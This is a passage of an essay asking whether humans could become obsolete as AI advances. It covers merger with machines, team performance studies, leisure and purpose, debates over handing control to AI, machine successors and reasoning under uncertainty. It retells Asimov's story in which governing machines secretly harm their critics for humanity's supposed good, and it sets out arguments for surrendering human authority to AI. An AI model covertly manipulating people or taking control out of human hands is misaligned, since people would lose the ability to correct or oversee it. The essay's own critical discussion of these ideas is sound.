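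In Moravec's scenario, someone who thought a thousand times faster would first need to become less easily bored, and then to enlarge her memory. She could also copy herself and later merge the copies' memories, or merge memories with other people. Since other people would often have better knowledge and skills than hers, she would keep replacing her own until she remembered mostly other people's experiences. Chalmers thinks a person could survive gradual enhancement if each stage were psychologically continuous with the one before. He may be right, but after all the changes Moravec describes, it is hard to say who has survived.

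### The lesson of the mitochondrion

Humans might also merge with AI without surgery. In September 2025 the biologists Paul Rainey and Michael Hochberg asked in PNAS whether humans and AI could become a single "evolutionary individual", a unit on which natural selection acts as a whole. *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?* (Bownds, 2025) reprints the opening of their article, in which they compare this with the origin of complex cells, when two kinds of microbe began living together and eventually became one cell that reproduced as a unit.

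The microbes became unequal partners. One gave rise to the nucleus, which regulates the cell, and the other became the mitochondrion, which supplies energy and has lost most of its genes. In a human-AI version, people might supply reproduction and energy while AI handled information, according to the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology. The Santa Fe Institute's *Could humans and AI become a new kind of evolutionary individual?* (2025) describes humans as possible "subcomponents of an AI-coordinated entity". Hochberg doesn't think this has to be threatening, because many earlier transitions took away the members' autonomy but produced more complex and stable forms of life. In the microbes' case, however, the cell became stable while the ancestor of the mitochondrion lost its autonomy.

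Rainey (2026), in *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, proposes a test for whether such a merger has happened. Combinations of humans and AI must differ from one another, reproduce as combinations, and pass on their organisation to their offspring. "Autogenic" means that the new part comes from within the lineage, as AI comes from humans, whereas the two microbes began as separate organisms. The Max Planck Society's *When does a tool become part of an individual?* (2026) points out that the paper doesn't predict that such a merger will happen.

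Rainey distinguishes three routes:

- **Permanent infrastructure.** AI systems influence which humans do well but don't reproduce, much like today's large models, which developers retrain and update. This fails the test because the combination has no offspring.
- **Partnership between lineages.** AI systems reproduce on their own and then form lasting partnerships with people. The partners' interests could conflict, so the partnership would need ways to punish or exclude cheats.
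- **Inheritance within families.** Parents pass AI systems on to their children, along with what the systems have learned. Rainey considers this the clearest candidate for a new individual.

Something that starts inside a lineage can also escape from it. Some cancers in dogs and Tasmanian devils spread from one animal to another and now evolve as separate lineages. AI could similarly begin as part of human life and end up as a competitor.

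Rainey (2023) explained how families might begin to inherit AI in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*. A law could require everyone to carry an AI device and copy its contents to their children's devices. Selection would then act on each person and device together, and would probably make them more dependent on each other. Parents already do a little of this when they hand down phones with their apps and subscriptions.

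He supports the idea with an experiment on bacteria. Two colleagues put red and green cells of the same species together in 60 small wells. Every two days they chose 30 wells and used each to start two new ones. The faster-growing green cells took over completely within 35 rounds when the wells were chosen at random, but both colours survived when the researchers chose the wells with the most even mixture. An outside rule can therefore make a pair evolve together even if one partner would otherwise drive out the other.

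We can learn much less from the experiment about families with phones. The bacteria stayed in their wells, but a company can update a model for parents, children and neighbours at once. A child's AI may therefore resemble her classmates' AI more than the one her mother grew up with. Thirty-five human generations would also take roughly 900 years. *Major transitions in sociocultural evolution* raises a more general doubt, arguing that human societies may have gone through major transitions without becoming new evolutionary individuals. Even a combination that passed Rainey's test would not necessarily have a single mind, and Shi (2026) treats that as a separate question in *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration*.

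Businesses are a more plausible case, because they could multiply much faster than families. Firms compete, but they don't usually have offspring that resemble them. But if a firm stored its routines, training and decision rules in an AI system, its owners could copy the system to a new site and hire people to work around it. The firms that could be copied most reliably would spread. Rainey expects these firms to hire and keep people who comply with the system, which might look like ordinary good management to those working there.

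### Do people and machines work better together?

Chess players tried working with machines early on. After losing to IBM's computer Deep Blue in 1997, the world champion Garry Kasparov promoted matches in which each player used a computer. In 2005, two amateurs with three computers won an online tournament open to any combination of people and machines, against a field that included grandmasters. The amateurs were unusually good at deciding which program to consult and when to trust it. Chess programs have since become so strong that a human partner can rarely improve on their moves.

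Other kinds of work show a similar pattern. In *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (2024), Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone pooled 106 experiments that compared people, AI systems and the two together. On average, the combination did better than people alone but worse than the better of the two alone, by a fairly small 0.23 standard deviations. Combining them tended to help on tasks where people were better than the AI and to hurt where the AI was better. Combinations also did better at creating things than at making decisions.

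Those experiments date from 2020 to 2023, when AI was much weaker. If the pattern still holds, improvements in AI will increase the number of tasks on which adding a human partner makes the results worse. People might still have something to contribute, because few of the experiments divided a job into parts and gave each part to whoever did it better, human or AI. But that kind of teamwork will last only as long as people do some parts better.

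People may also become less useful partners because of how they use AI. *Group Selection as a Safeguard Against AI Substitution* (Zhong, Eisenmann and colleagues, 2026) compares using AI as a complement with using it as a substitute. For example, a student can ask for suggestions and write the essay herself, or ask AI for the whole essay. The researchers assume that both uses bring people closer to the best existing work but make their results more alike, and that substitution has the stronger effect on both.

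In their model, each generation learns from the most skilled person available, whose skill is z. Most learners fall short of z, but a few surpass it, and the best of them becomes the model for the next generation. The number α measures how far learners typically fall short, and β measures how much their results vary. From the distribution that the researchers use, it follows that with N learners, on average,

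average learner's skill = z − α + 0.58β

best learner's skill = z − α + (0.58 + log N)β

where log is the natural logarithm. Variation therefore matters much more for the best learner than for the average one. The table applies these formulas to 1,000 people, with α = 5 and β = 1 chosen for illustration. As in one of the paper's comparisons, complementing reduces α by 20 per cent and β by 5 per cent, while substituting halves both.

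| How everyone uses AI | Average learner compared with z | Best learner compared with z |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | −4.4 | +2.5 |
| As a complement | −3.5 | +3.1 |
| As a substitute | −2.2 | +1.2 |

In a mixed population everyone learns from the same best person, so people who use AI as a substitute have the highest average skill. Others notice and copy them, which is a sensible choice for each person. But once everyone has switched, progress slows, and the best person improves on the last generation's best by only 1.2 instead of 3.1. In one set of the researchers' simulations, a population where using AI as a complement spread was at first behind one where using it as a substitute spread, but overtook it after 18 generations.

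Complementing can still beat substitution if people learn mostly from their own group. A group of complementers then has time to pull ahead before substitution reaches it, and other groups start to copy its methods. This happened in one simulation in which 85 per cent of people's encounters were within their own group. With different assumptions about AI's effects, the figure had to be above 90 per cent. Modern companies would find that hard to achieve because they hire one another's staff and buy the same software.

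Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that their model lacks strong empirical support. They also assume that AI always makes results less varied. An AI system that made its own discoveries could add variety, and progress might then continue even as people contributed less and less.

### When merging is a form of replacement

Butler tested people's dependence on machines by asking what would happen if they gave the machines up. We can test a merger in a similar way, by asking what would happen if someone removed the human part. If Kurzweil's technology made a person a million times more intelligent, her original brain might supply only about a millionth of her thinking. Removing it would then make little difference, as would removing the workers from Restrepo's AGI economy. That need not matter to her if she is still the same person and still decides what she wants. But if the merger has ended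 her life or her consciousness, a machine has replaced her, even if her friends believe she survived.

If humans were like mitochondria, removing them would do great damage, since complex cells generally depend on mitochondria. But mitochondria don't govern the cell, and they can no longer live without it. Workers in an AI-run firm are still partners in it if they can leave or change its software, but they are more like mitochondria if every employer uses the same system and nobody can alter it.

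A merger could also save some people from replacement but not others. Anyone who couldn't afford the operation, or didn't want it, would have to compete with enhanced humans as well as machines. Bernal's unaltered majority ended up in a zoo for roughly this reason. Even people who want to merge may have to wait too long. AI agents can already do a day's programming, while brain implants are still helping paralysed people to speak and use computers. Unless implants improve quickly, most people will need another way to keep their income and influence long before they can merge with machines.

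## Could human obsolescence be a good outcome?

People who cannot keep up with machines might still be glad to have them if machines did all the necessary work and people lived well without being needed. Another hopeful view is that machines could replace humanity and be worthy heirs. Someone can welcome the first outcome and be appalled by the second, so each needs its own defence.

### Keynes and the fifteen-hour week

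The British economist John Maynard Keynes described a mild version of the leisured future in *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930). He predicted that living standards in the most advanced countries would rise between four and eight times in a hundred years, which requires growth of only 1.4 to 2.1 per cent a year. By then, he thought, people would easily meet their basic needs and would share the remaining work in three-hour shifts, partly because most would be discontented without any.

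Keynes worried more about the leisure than the money. He believed that evolution had shaped people to struggle for survival, so ending the struggle would deprive them of their "traditional purpose". He thought that most of the idle rich, who already lived without it, had failed to live well. He quoted a charwoman's epitaph in which she looked forward to doing nothing for ever in heaven and leaving the singing to others. Keynes thought that only the singers would find a life of leisure tolerable.

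Keynes's forecast about money has done well, since Britain already produces more than four times as much per person as in 1930, but his forecast about leisure has not. According to Project Syndicate's *Labor's Paradise Lost*, working hours stopped falling in the 1980s, and the well-off took most of the later gains in productivity. Keynes's essay offers another possible explanation, which is that people's basic needs have a limit but their wish to be better off than their neighbours may not. People could therefore keep working to stay ahead of one another however much the economy grows.

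If machines did all the work, people would get leisure whether they wanted it or not, so the failure of Keynes's forecast is little evidence of how happy they would be. It does show that a country can become rich enough for general leisure without arranging for anyone to have it. People today also still run their own factories and governments, so they are far from obsolete.

### Purpose when machines do everything better

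In *Deep Utopia* (2024), the philosopher Nick Bostrom considers a harder case, in which machines do every useful thing better than people can. He distinguishes shallow redundancy, in which people lose their jobs and turn to other activities, from deep redundancy, in which many of those activities lose their point too. Someone who runs to stay fit could take a pill with the same effect. A father who reads to his daughter to help her learn might find that a machine teaches her better. Much of what people do in their free time is unpaid work for themselves or their families, and machines could take over that work too.

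Bostrom thinks much of what makes life worthwhile would survive human obsolescence. Pleasure needs no further purpose, and people can value an activity for its own sake. They can also adopt goals that no machine can reach for them. A golfer wants to get the ball into the hole by hitting it with a club, so a robot that drops it in does not achieve her goal. People can give each other such goals too, as when a mother wants a cake that her son baked himself.

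These purposes may feel less meaningful to a former nurse, because her patients needed her and nobody suffers if she gives up golf. But that is a poor reason to keep people ill. Hardly anyone would reject a cure for cancer to preserve the sense of purpose that oncologists get from treating it.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, is less worried about people losing their sense of purpose. In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, he points out that most people are not the best in the world at anything and do not seem to mind. He enjoys swimming and video games, though neither produces economic value, and he thinks meaning comes mostly from relationships. He adds that hunter-gatherers might have thought our lives meaningless because we have given up hunting and its rituals.

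In *Spitting in the Face of Glaude*, Jack Despain Zhou (2026) describes a friend who asked Claude to improve the record for a tool-assisted run of the video game *Pokémon Blue*, in which players use software to plan the fastest possible route through the game. The friend had never attempted such a run, but he had the world record after a couple of days of prompting. Zhou came away feeling that he did not want this future.

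Chess supports Amodei's view, because people still play it and watch other people play it decades after machines became stronger. Players kept human chess separate and made rules against outside help. Zhou's example shows what can happen where a contest already allows software. People could probably protect many kinds of achievement by agreeing to exclude machines, though these agreements would be harder to enforce if everyone carried a very capable assistant.

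Amodei thinks it will be harder to decide how people should get an income once the economy no longer needs them. He suspects a universal basic income would be only a small part of the answer. He also mentions an economy in which AI systems give people resources for whatever the systems judge worth rewarding, with that judgement ultimately derived from human values. He says every such scheme has many possible problems, and nobody can know whether one makes sense without a lot of experimentation. But experiments are useful only if people can end the ones that go badly, and it is unclear how they would do that if the AI systems held the resources.

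### Asimov's kind machines

Isaac Asimov imagined such an arrangement working well in his short story "The Evitable Conflict" (1950). In 2052, four giant computers called the Machines manage the economies of the Earth's four regions, and people have escaped poverty and war. Then small errors appear. Stephen Byerley, the elected World Co-ordinator, discovers that the errors have harmed people connected with the Society for Humanity, which opposes the Machines. He suspects its members of disobeying the Machines in order to discredit them and wants to suppress the movement.

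Susan Calvin, an expert on robots, tells Byerley that the Machines are making the errors deliberately. Their most basic rule forbids them to harm humanity or let it come to harm, and they have concluded that it would suffer without them. They therefore do slight damage to their opponents' careers and businesses, and keep quiet about it to avoid causing anger. Byerley is horrified that humanity has lost its say in its own future. Calvin replies that it never had one, because economic forces and the struggle for resources always decided matters, and that at least something competent is now in charge.

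Calvin is partly right, since nobody chose the Great Depression. But people noticed it and responded. Voters removed governments, and economists such as Keynes rethought their subject. In Asimov's story, people cannot respond to the Machines' decisions because they do not know what the Machines have decided. Byerley also cannot check Calvin's explanation. He would see the same errors if the Machines had become malicious and were getting rid of their critics. Asimov can assure his readers that the Machines mean well, but the people living under them would have to trust that they do.

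### What would have to last

People who were no longer needed could keep living well only if three conditions held. They would need secure claims on income, land and energy, a problem discussed earlier in connection with ownership and taxes. The machines would have to stay aligned, even after redesigning themselves many times. And people would need a way to change course if either condition began to fail.

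An arrangement that looks very safe in any one year can still be risky over the long run if people cannot change course when it fails. Suppose, for illustration, that each year there is a 1 per cent chance that something goes badly wrong with people's incomes or the machines' alignment. If people can never repair such a failure, the good life has about a 37 per cent chance of lasting a century. If they can repair nine failures out of ten, the chance rises to about 90 per cent.

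A legal right to change course would not be enough if people no longer understood the work machines had taken over. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Amanda Castro, 2026) reports that the historian Yuval Noah Harari said his biggest fear was that within five, ten or twenty years nobody would understand finance, politics or science any more. Voters could then decide to stop using the machines but would not know what to replace them with. To keep the option open, a country would have to pay every year to train people in work that machines did better, even though the training would seem pointless until it was needed. Similarly, navies might teach sailors to navigate by the stars in case satellites fail.

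In *Being Against Handoverism*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) discusses Boaz Barak's proposal that people use aligned AI to monitor other AI systems and keep misaligned ones too weak to endanger the world. Barak acknowledges that this requires a limit on how fast AI improves, and he does not know a good way to set or enforce one. Mowshowitz thinks every plan for building superintelligence without putting AI in charge is either unstable or worse than putting AI in charge. The only better plan he knows of is not to build superintelligence.

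### The case for handing over

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Tom Davidson argues that putting AI in charge could be the right choice. He thinks decisions should be judged by whether they are good for people or are what people would have wanted, and that people often decide badly. If an AI system were more competent and better motivated, he argues, refusing to let it decide could be a "grave mistake". He compares human leaders in such a world to a ten-year-old making big decisions. He also thinks handing decisions to AI could increase people's effective control, because they would be more likely to get the results they wanted.

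Davidson's argument works best for decisions where people know what they want but lack the skill to get it. An airline passenger, for example, has more control over reaching Lisbon if she leaves the flying to a pilot, but she chose the destination herself. The argument is weaker where people disagree about what to want, because an AI can't work out whose wishes to follow just by being more competent. Some people would let an AI choose the goals as well. *Handing over humanity* (Ruxandra Teslo, 2026) quotes the blogger Scott Alexander, who would ask a godlike AI to "please arrange the world as you see fit", provided people had first satisfied themselves that it was fully aligned.

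Supporters of handing control to machines often point to self-driving cars, according to *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Madison Mills, 2026). They say that once cars drive more safely than people do, it makes sense for people to drive much less. This is a good argument about driving, because everyone agrees that fewer crashes are better and millions of separate journeys supply the evidence. It is harder to apply to government, where there is no agreed measure of success and humanity could not repeat the handover many times to see how often it went well.

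Mills reported that some Anthropic employees expect humanity to hand authority to superintelligent systems and think that in many cases it should. Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. Castro reported that Amodei distinguished letting AI govern society from letting it complete a task such as designing a cancer drug, and that he said AI should remain subject to democratic processes. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has called a gradual handover of society's future a "terrible idea". Mowshowitz found Amodei's reply consistent with his earlier public statements. Connor Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, thinks Amodei's writing supports the opposite conclusion.

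Amodei's distinction is hard to maintain over time. Governing consists largely of tasks, such as drafting a budget or deciding who qualifies for a benefit. An AI system could take over each of these from beginning to end without anyone proposing that it should govern. The distinction would hold only if people kept making the decisions that direct the other work, and still understood them well enough to decide differently.

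### Teslo's objection

Teslo's objection applies even if everything goes to plan. She heard an employee of a large AI company say casually that rule by a benevolent AI was not his preferred outcome, but that he could see no other and it was much better than everyone dying. In the futures she heard described as good, people live comfortably in a civilisation they no longer direct. She cannot see what democracy would mean in such a future, or when most of humanity would have agreed to it. She also asks how anyone could establish that an AI was benevolent enough to be trusted with everything.

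Williams estimates that 30 to 40 per cent of people in AI safety support a handover. She had lived in San Francisco for three weeks when her essay appeared, so the figure is best treated as an impression. She accepts that people who build a technology are not especially good at predicting its effects, but she thinks their views deserve attention because they hold them sincerely and may act on them.

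Zhou goes further and argues that no AI could ever be perfectly aligned with humanity, because people want incompatible things and even a single person is a "coalition of wills" that never fully agrees. A permanent settlement would therefore create permanent losers, who would be right to reject it. This is a serious problem for a single AI that decides everything, but less so for more limited delegation. Courts and parliaments also have to choose between incompatible wishes, and people accept their decisions partly because the losers can try again at the next election.

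Davidson could answer that preserving self-government might lead to millions of deaths, for example if human leaders started a war that an aligned AI would have avoided. Amodei, by contrast, has argued that society should never give up self-determination for efficiency or security. Most people probably hold a view somewhere in between. They let doctors choose their treatment but would not let them choose whom they marry, even if doctors were good at it.

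### Machines as heirs

In *Mind Children* (1988), Hans Moravec imagined that machines would work for people for a while, keeping them comfortable and idle, and then leave to seek their own fortunes, as grown children do, while humans, their ageing parents, faded away. He thought little would be lost, because the machines could remember almost everything about us.

Comparing human obsolescence to parents giving way to their children makes it sound gentler than it is. Parents grow old and die whether or not they have children, but humanity has no natural lifespan, so machines would be replacing a species that could otherwise have continued.

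Richard Sutton, a pioneer of methods that let machines learn from trial and error, argued in a 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel that AI, or humans enhanced by it, will inevitably succeed humans as they are now. He gave four reasons: no organisation speaks for humanity or can make it follow one plan, researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works, they will not stop at the human level, and the most intelligent beings tend to gain resources and power over time. He thinks people can choose whether to regard these successors as their offspring and be proud of them.

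Daniel Faggella, who writes about the long-term future of intelligence, sets a higher standard. He defines a "worthy successor" as an intelligence so capable and morally valuable that one would want it, rather than humanity, to determine the future of life. He thinks it should be conscious and able to keep developing new abilities. Faggella wants governments to co-operate and slow the race to build AI, because the race could easily produce a successor that is powerful but worthless.

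Other enthusiasts compare humanity to a bootloader, a small program that starts a computer, loads the main system and then has nothing left to do. In 2014 Elon Musk hoped that humans were not just a bootloader for digital superintelligence. In October 2026 he wrote that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be "a great success condition for a biological bootloader", in a post reproduced in Émile Torres's *Would the Singularity Foment War?* (2026). Many readers took him to mean that machines should replace people. He did not say so outright, and International Business Times UK's *Elon Musk Says Humanity Serving as Biological Bootloader for Machine Intelligence* (2026) describes him as still concerned about AI safety. Ginevra Davis is more explicit in Arena Magazine's *The Silicon Man*. She proposes that creating successors may be humanity's purpose, and Teslo quotes her as writing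 that "man evolved to mine the silicon".

Evolution cannot give people a purpose of that kind. It explains how they got the hands and brains to mine silicon, but they can use the same abilities to make nerve gas. To show that people ought to build successors, Davis needs a separate argument that the result would be good.

### Would replacing people be worth it?

The best argument that human obsolescence could be good starts from the idea that value does not depend on species. Most people would agree that torturing an intelligent alien is wrong, and it is hard to see why being made of silicon should matter more than being from another planet. If machines could have lives as good as ours, and there could be far more of them, a world full of machines might contain much more of what makes life worth living.

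But nobody knows whether machines would be conscious. Chalmers's argument about gradual replacement concerned electronic parts that copy a particular brain neuron by neuron, so it gives little reason to think that an AI system with a completely different design would be conscious. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 10 per cent chance machines would be conscious, and that a trillion of them could exist with lives as good as ours. The table compares three futures by the number of lives worth living, in billions.

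| | If machines are conscious (10%) | If they are not (90%) | Average, weighted by probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans only | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Machines only | 1,000 | 0 | 100 |
| Both, with 1 per cent fewer machines | 998 | 8 | 107 |

On these numbers, there is still a case for building machines despite uncertainty about whether they would be conscious, because the possible gain is so large. But keeping people as well is better on average than replacing them, and it avoids a 90 per cent chance of a universe in which nobody feels anything.

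That conclusion depends on people needing few resources. If supporting eight billion people meant giving up more than 8 per cent of the machines, the machines-only future would have the highest average. There would then be a moral case, as well as an economic one, against letting Duvenaud's family live on an acre that could support millions of artificial minds. Anyone who finds this monstrous must reject some of the reasoning behind the table, most likely the assumption that enough new lives can make up for the loss of existing ones.

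The philosopher G. A. Cohen gave a reason to oppose replacing humans, even with something better. He thought people should often keep a valuable thing even when they could replace it with something slightly better, because they value that particular thing and not just the amount of value in it. For example, a museum would not burn a good painting to make room for a better one. His view leaves open how much better a replacement would have to be to justify the loss, so it gives existing people a strong claim to remain without proving that nothing could outweigh that claim.

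### Consent and inevitability

People alive today have not agreed to be succeeded by machines, and they could not easily do so. A vote would leave a minority who had refused, and a permanent decision would also bind people not yet born. Parents also have children without the children's consent, but they do not usually plan for them to be the last generation. The objection from lack of consent is weakest if humanity shrinks because couples choose to have few children. That would involve no force, although nobody would have chosen the overall result.

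Sutton would reply that consent does not matter if succession is going to happen anyway. But people know they will die, and they still object to murder. Even if machines were certain to succeed humans eventually, it would matter greatly whether this took fifty years or fifty thousand, and whether the people living through it were treated kindly.

It is also uncertain whether replacement is inevitable. Sutton's first step, that humanity cannot agree on a single plan, describes politics as it is today. Countries have sometimes held back from technologies they could develop, and scientists have not cloned people in the decades since they cloned a sheep. Restraint was easier there because human cloning promised nobody much money or military power, so the example gives little reason to expect restraint when a rival might gain an advantage. The belief that nobody can stop may make stopping harder,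 if each company concludes that its own restraint would be useless.

### Where facts run out

In a hypothetical country, an AI system has governed well for fifty years. The inhabitants can dismiss it at any election, and they have kept enough trained people to manage without it. Davidson's case would be very strong there, and Teslo would have lost most of her reasons to object, because the inhabitants would still be directing their own future. Whether such a country is possible is a factual question that depends on whether people can check an AI's intentions and whether competition would let them keep paying for skills they hardly ever used.

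If elections disappeared but the good results continued, Davidson would still have the good decisions he cares about, but Zhou would still object because he thinks no single force deserves authority over everyone, however kind it is. More facts about the results wouldn't settle their disagreement, which is about whether governing oneself is valuable only because it usually helps people get what they want.

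A reliable test for consciousness would likewise settle only part of the argument about succession. If machines turned out to feel nothing, Faggella would no longer consider them worthy successors, and Moravec's machine heirs would be little more than a detailed record of humanity. If they did have rich inner lives, people would still have to decide whether those lives could replace human ones. Butler's treatise writer, who put his own descendants first, might have wanted to destroy the machines even if he accepted that they were happy.

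## What does it mean to call human obsolescence an open question?

Davidson and Zhou could agree on every fact about human obsolescence and still disagree about whether it would be good. Whether it will happen is a factual question, but it is also open, because the available evidence and methods are not yet enough to settle it.

No single result could close the question of human obsolescence the way a proof can close a question in mathematics. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann proposed that certain zeros of a function, which are closely related to the pattern of the prime numbers, all lie on a single line. Mathematicians looked for a proof for more than a century and a half, but they agreed on what the claim meant, and a single zero off the line would have refuted it. Nothing anyone did could make it true or false. A proof arrived in November 2026 and closed the question for everybody.

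### What keeps the question open

The evidence is limited because nobody has ever observed a society that could manage without human work. The history of horses, oil states and mathematical models each resemble such a society in a few respects. Better evidence will emerge with time, though some of it may come too late to be useful.

Experts also disagree, as Kulveit and Davidson do about who would lose power. Disagreement is weaker evidence that a question is open than it seems, since some experts may be wrong. Jedlička expects experts to keep disagreeing about AI, partly because so much money depends on the answer. He is probably right, but we can learn little about the strength of the evidence from a dispute that lasts because people have money at stake.

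Part of the difficulty is only about what words mean. If everyone had Moravec's operation, one observer might say that humans had died out and another that they were thriving, even if both agreed on every fact about the brains and machines. Careful definitions would settle that dispute.

Agreeing on a method is harder. Economists model wages, biologists model selection, and historians look for precedents. Restrepo's model, for example, contains no elections, while Lo and Zhao's leaves out wages. There is no accepted way to combine these approaches, or to check a forecast for the next century the way mathematicians check a proof.

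Even a perfect method could not reveal choices that people have not yet made. Jedlička gives the example of railway track widths. British companies built tracks of different widths until Parliament set a standard with the Gauge Act of 1846. The United States had more than twenty incompatible widths before its Civil War, and the Union's victory helped one of them become the standard. An engineer who knew everything about locomotives in 1840 could not have predicted either result. Similarly, someone who understood AI completely would still not know what laws people will pass about it.

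That doesn't mean anybody can choose the outcome. The two insurance firms in the earlier example were each free to keep their reviewers, but competition still pushed both to stop. How much choice people have as a group is also in dispute.

### A formal list of open problems

The Riemann hypothesis was on the list of problems that David Hilbert presented to mathematicians in 1900. Researchers in artificial life, who study lifelike systems made of software, chemicals or robots, wanted a list of their own. In 2000, *Open Problems in Artificial Life*, by Bedau, McCaskill and colleagues, listed fourteen problems that had come out of a conference discussion. The twelfth is to "evaluate the influence of machines on the next major evolutionary transition of life".

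That wording covers more than human obsolescence. It assumes that there will be another transition, and the task is "to predict and explain" the role of machines in it. Machines might be central to the transition if ones that evolve by themselves became established in the natural world. They might also play a supporting role by providing infrastructure that alters the speed or direction of change. Somebody could therefore solve the problem by showing that machines will only help people evolve in a new direction. The problem's place on the list shows that scientists took the influence of machines seriously, but not that they thought replacement was likely.

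What would count as progress is also much less clear than it was for Riemann's hypothesis. The first problem on the list is to make a simple organism in the laboratory from non-living chemicals, and biologists could examine the result. Bedau and colleagues call the twelfth and three others more speculative, and say the whole list "may best be viewed as ten challenges plus four areas of investigation". They hoped for significant progress on the first ten within a decade. For the twelfth, they suggested sources of clues, such as theories of earlier transitions and people's growing dependence on machines, but admitted that there was little consensus about those theories.

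They did think researchers could make progress by solving precise smaller problems. Rainey's test for a merger of humans and AI is one example, because it gives biologists something definite to check.

### Why "open" does not mean fifty-fifty

Someone with no information might give every possible answer the same probability, a rule that philosophers call the principle of indifference. If the only answers are that people become obsolete or that they don't, each gets 50 per cent. If the answers are instead that people keep control, live in comfortable dependence on machines, merge with them, or die out, each gets 25 per cent. The chance that humans are no longer in charge as before has then risen from 50 to 75 per cent without any new information.

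The figure is just as easy to bring back down. People might keep control because they ban advanced AI, because they govern it well, or because it never becomes good enough to replace them. If those count as three separate answers, there are six in all, and the chance that humans lose their old position returns to 50 per cent.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) explains that the same thing happens with quantities. Suppose, for illustration, that machines will take over all human roles at a steady pace, taking between 50 and 200 years. If every length of time in that range is equally likely, the chance that they will finish within a century is one in three. But the same range can be expressed as a speed, between 0.5 and 2 per cent of human roles a year. If every speed in that range is equally likely, the chance is two in three.

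The future of humans and machines is more like an example from the philosopher Adam Elga than like a coin toss. In his example, a stranger pulls a tube of toothpaste out of a bag, then a live jellyfish, then a travel-sized tube of toothpaste. Nobody can work out how likely the next object is to be toothpaste by counting the possibilities, because there is no natural way to list them.

Calling the question open doesn't mean that all answers are equally plausible. Evidence can make some answers very unlikely without showing which one is right. The best AI agents still fail at more than half of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index, so there is little reason to expect people to be obsolete within a year. It would also be rash to assume that machines will never do more than they do now.

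### How to leave a question open

Friedman (2017), in *Why Suspend Judging?*, thinks that someone who suspends judgement takes an attitude towards a question and keeps it on their list of things to find out. For example, a detective and a rubbish collector may pick up the same objects at a crime scene, but only the detective is trying to learn who did it. In everyday speech, suspending judgement just means having no opinion. Friedman argues that this isn't enough, because a rock has no opinion either.

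Friedman finds a similar idea in the ancient sceptic Sextus Empiricus. Sextus distinguished philosophers who thought they had found the truth, those who thought nobody could find it, and the sceptics, who were still investigating. Someone who says today that nobody can know whether machines will replace humans takes the second position and has stopped investigating, as has someone who thinks replacement is inevitable.

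McGrath, in *Is Suspension of Judgment a Question-Directed Attitude?*, objects to Friedman's account on the grounds that a person can suspend judgement and also stop inquiring, for instance because better evidence may come out next year. Friedman (2024), in *suspension of judgment is a question-directed attitude*, replies that she never meant that the person must be actively investigating. The attitude she means is more like curiosity, which can last for years without leading to any action. The reply is fair, though it makes her claim much weaker. The weaker claim is enough for a question about the next century, since most people will never study the question but can still notice when something relevant happens.

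Friedman also points out that people can suspend judgement without knowing all the possible answers. Someone who has never heard of sulphur can still wonder what the Earth's core is made of. Human obsolescence may have outcomes that nobody has thought of yet, which is another reason not to divide the probability equally among the four on the list.

The same probability estimate can rest on a lot of evidence or very little. Someone might give a 50 per cent chance of heads both to a coin that has landed heads in about half of a hundred tosses and to a coin that nobody has ever tossed. If each coin then lands heads once, the estimate for the first hardly changes, while the estimate for the second rises to 67 per cent, assuming every possible bias seemed equally likely at the start. Philosophers say that the evidence about the two coins has the same balance but different weight. The evidence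 about human obsolescence has little weight, so a sensible person's estimate should be easy to change.

Some philosophers prefer to represent such a belief by a set of probabilities, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares to a committee. Each member holds a precise opinion that is consistent with the evidence. Suppose the members' estimates of the chance of obsolescence range from 10 to 60 per cent, and they then observe something three times as likely if obsolescence is coming as if it isn't. Every member's estimate rises, but they still disagree, with estimates now ranging from 25 to 82 per cent.

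This fails if the committee includes every opinion from 0 to 100 per cent. Members between the extremes still change their opinions, but the committee's range stays the same whatever the evidence. A person who really meant "it could be anything" could therefore never learn from experience, however modest that answer sounds. One proposed solution is that nobody is entitled to such complete ignorance. That seems right here, because we already know a good deal about how people and institutions respond to new machines.

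### Acting without knowing the odds

Keynes thought some questions could not be answered even with a range of numbers. In *The General Theory of Employment*, Keynes (1937) used "uncertain" not for roulette, whose odds anybody can calculate, but for matters such as the prospect of a European war, the price of copper twenty years ahead, the obsolescence of a new invention, or the position of private wealth-owners in 1970. Of such matters he wrote, "We simply do not know." The last two examples are close to the present subject, which concerns whether people will become obsolete and what will happen to those who own the machines.

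He may have gone too far in saying there was no basis for any calculable probability. Someone who thought war in Europe more likely than not in 1937 was surely more reasonable than someone who thought the chance was one in a million. But he was clear that ignorance did not excuse inaction. War broke out in September 1939, two and a half years after his article appeared, and the countries that had begun to rearm without knowing the odds were better off for it.

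Keynes also observed that people cope by assuming the future will resemble the present more than experience justifies, trusting that current prices already reflect what is coming, and copying one another. A student choosing a career in 2026 may do all three. She might look at today's salaries, take comfort that employers are still hiring, and apply for the same course as her friends. Keynes warned that confidence built this way can collapse suddenly because it has so little basis. Most people's calm about obsolescence is therefore poor evidence that they have nothing to worry about.

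People can sometimes choose well without agreeing on a probability. Suppose a town can train more nurses, which would gain it £15 million if people are still needed and lose it £10 million if they are not. It can also buy shares in AI companies for its residents, which would lose it £10 million if people are still needed and gain it £15 million if they are not. Councillors who cannot estimate the odds cannot tell whether either plan alone is a good bet, but if the town adopts both, it gains £5 million in either case.

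The sums come from a pair of coin bets that Elga used to argue that rational people need precise probabilities. Without them, he argued, people might turn down both bets and miss a certain gain. Other philosophers replied that a sensible rule for choosing can forbid this without requiring precise probabilities, and he accepted the correction. Real policies seldom cancel out so exactly, and the shares would be worthless if the residents could not enforce their claim. But the example shows that a council doesn't have to wait for the experts to agree.

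### Predictions that change what they predict

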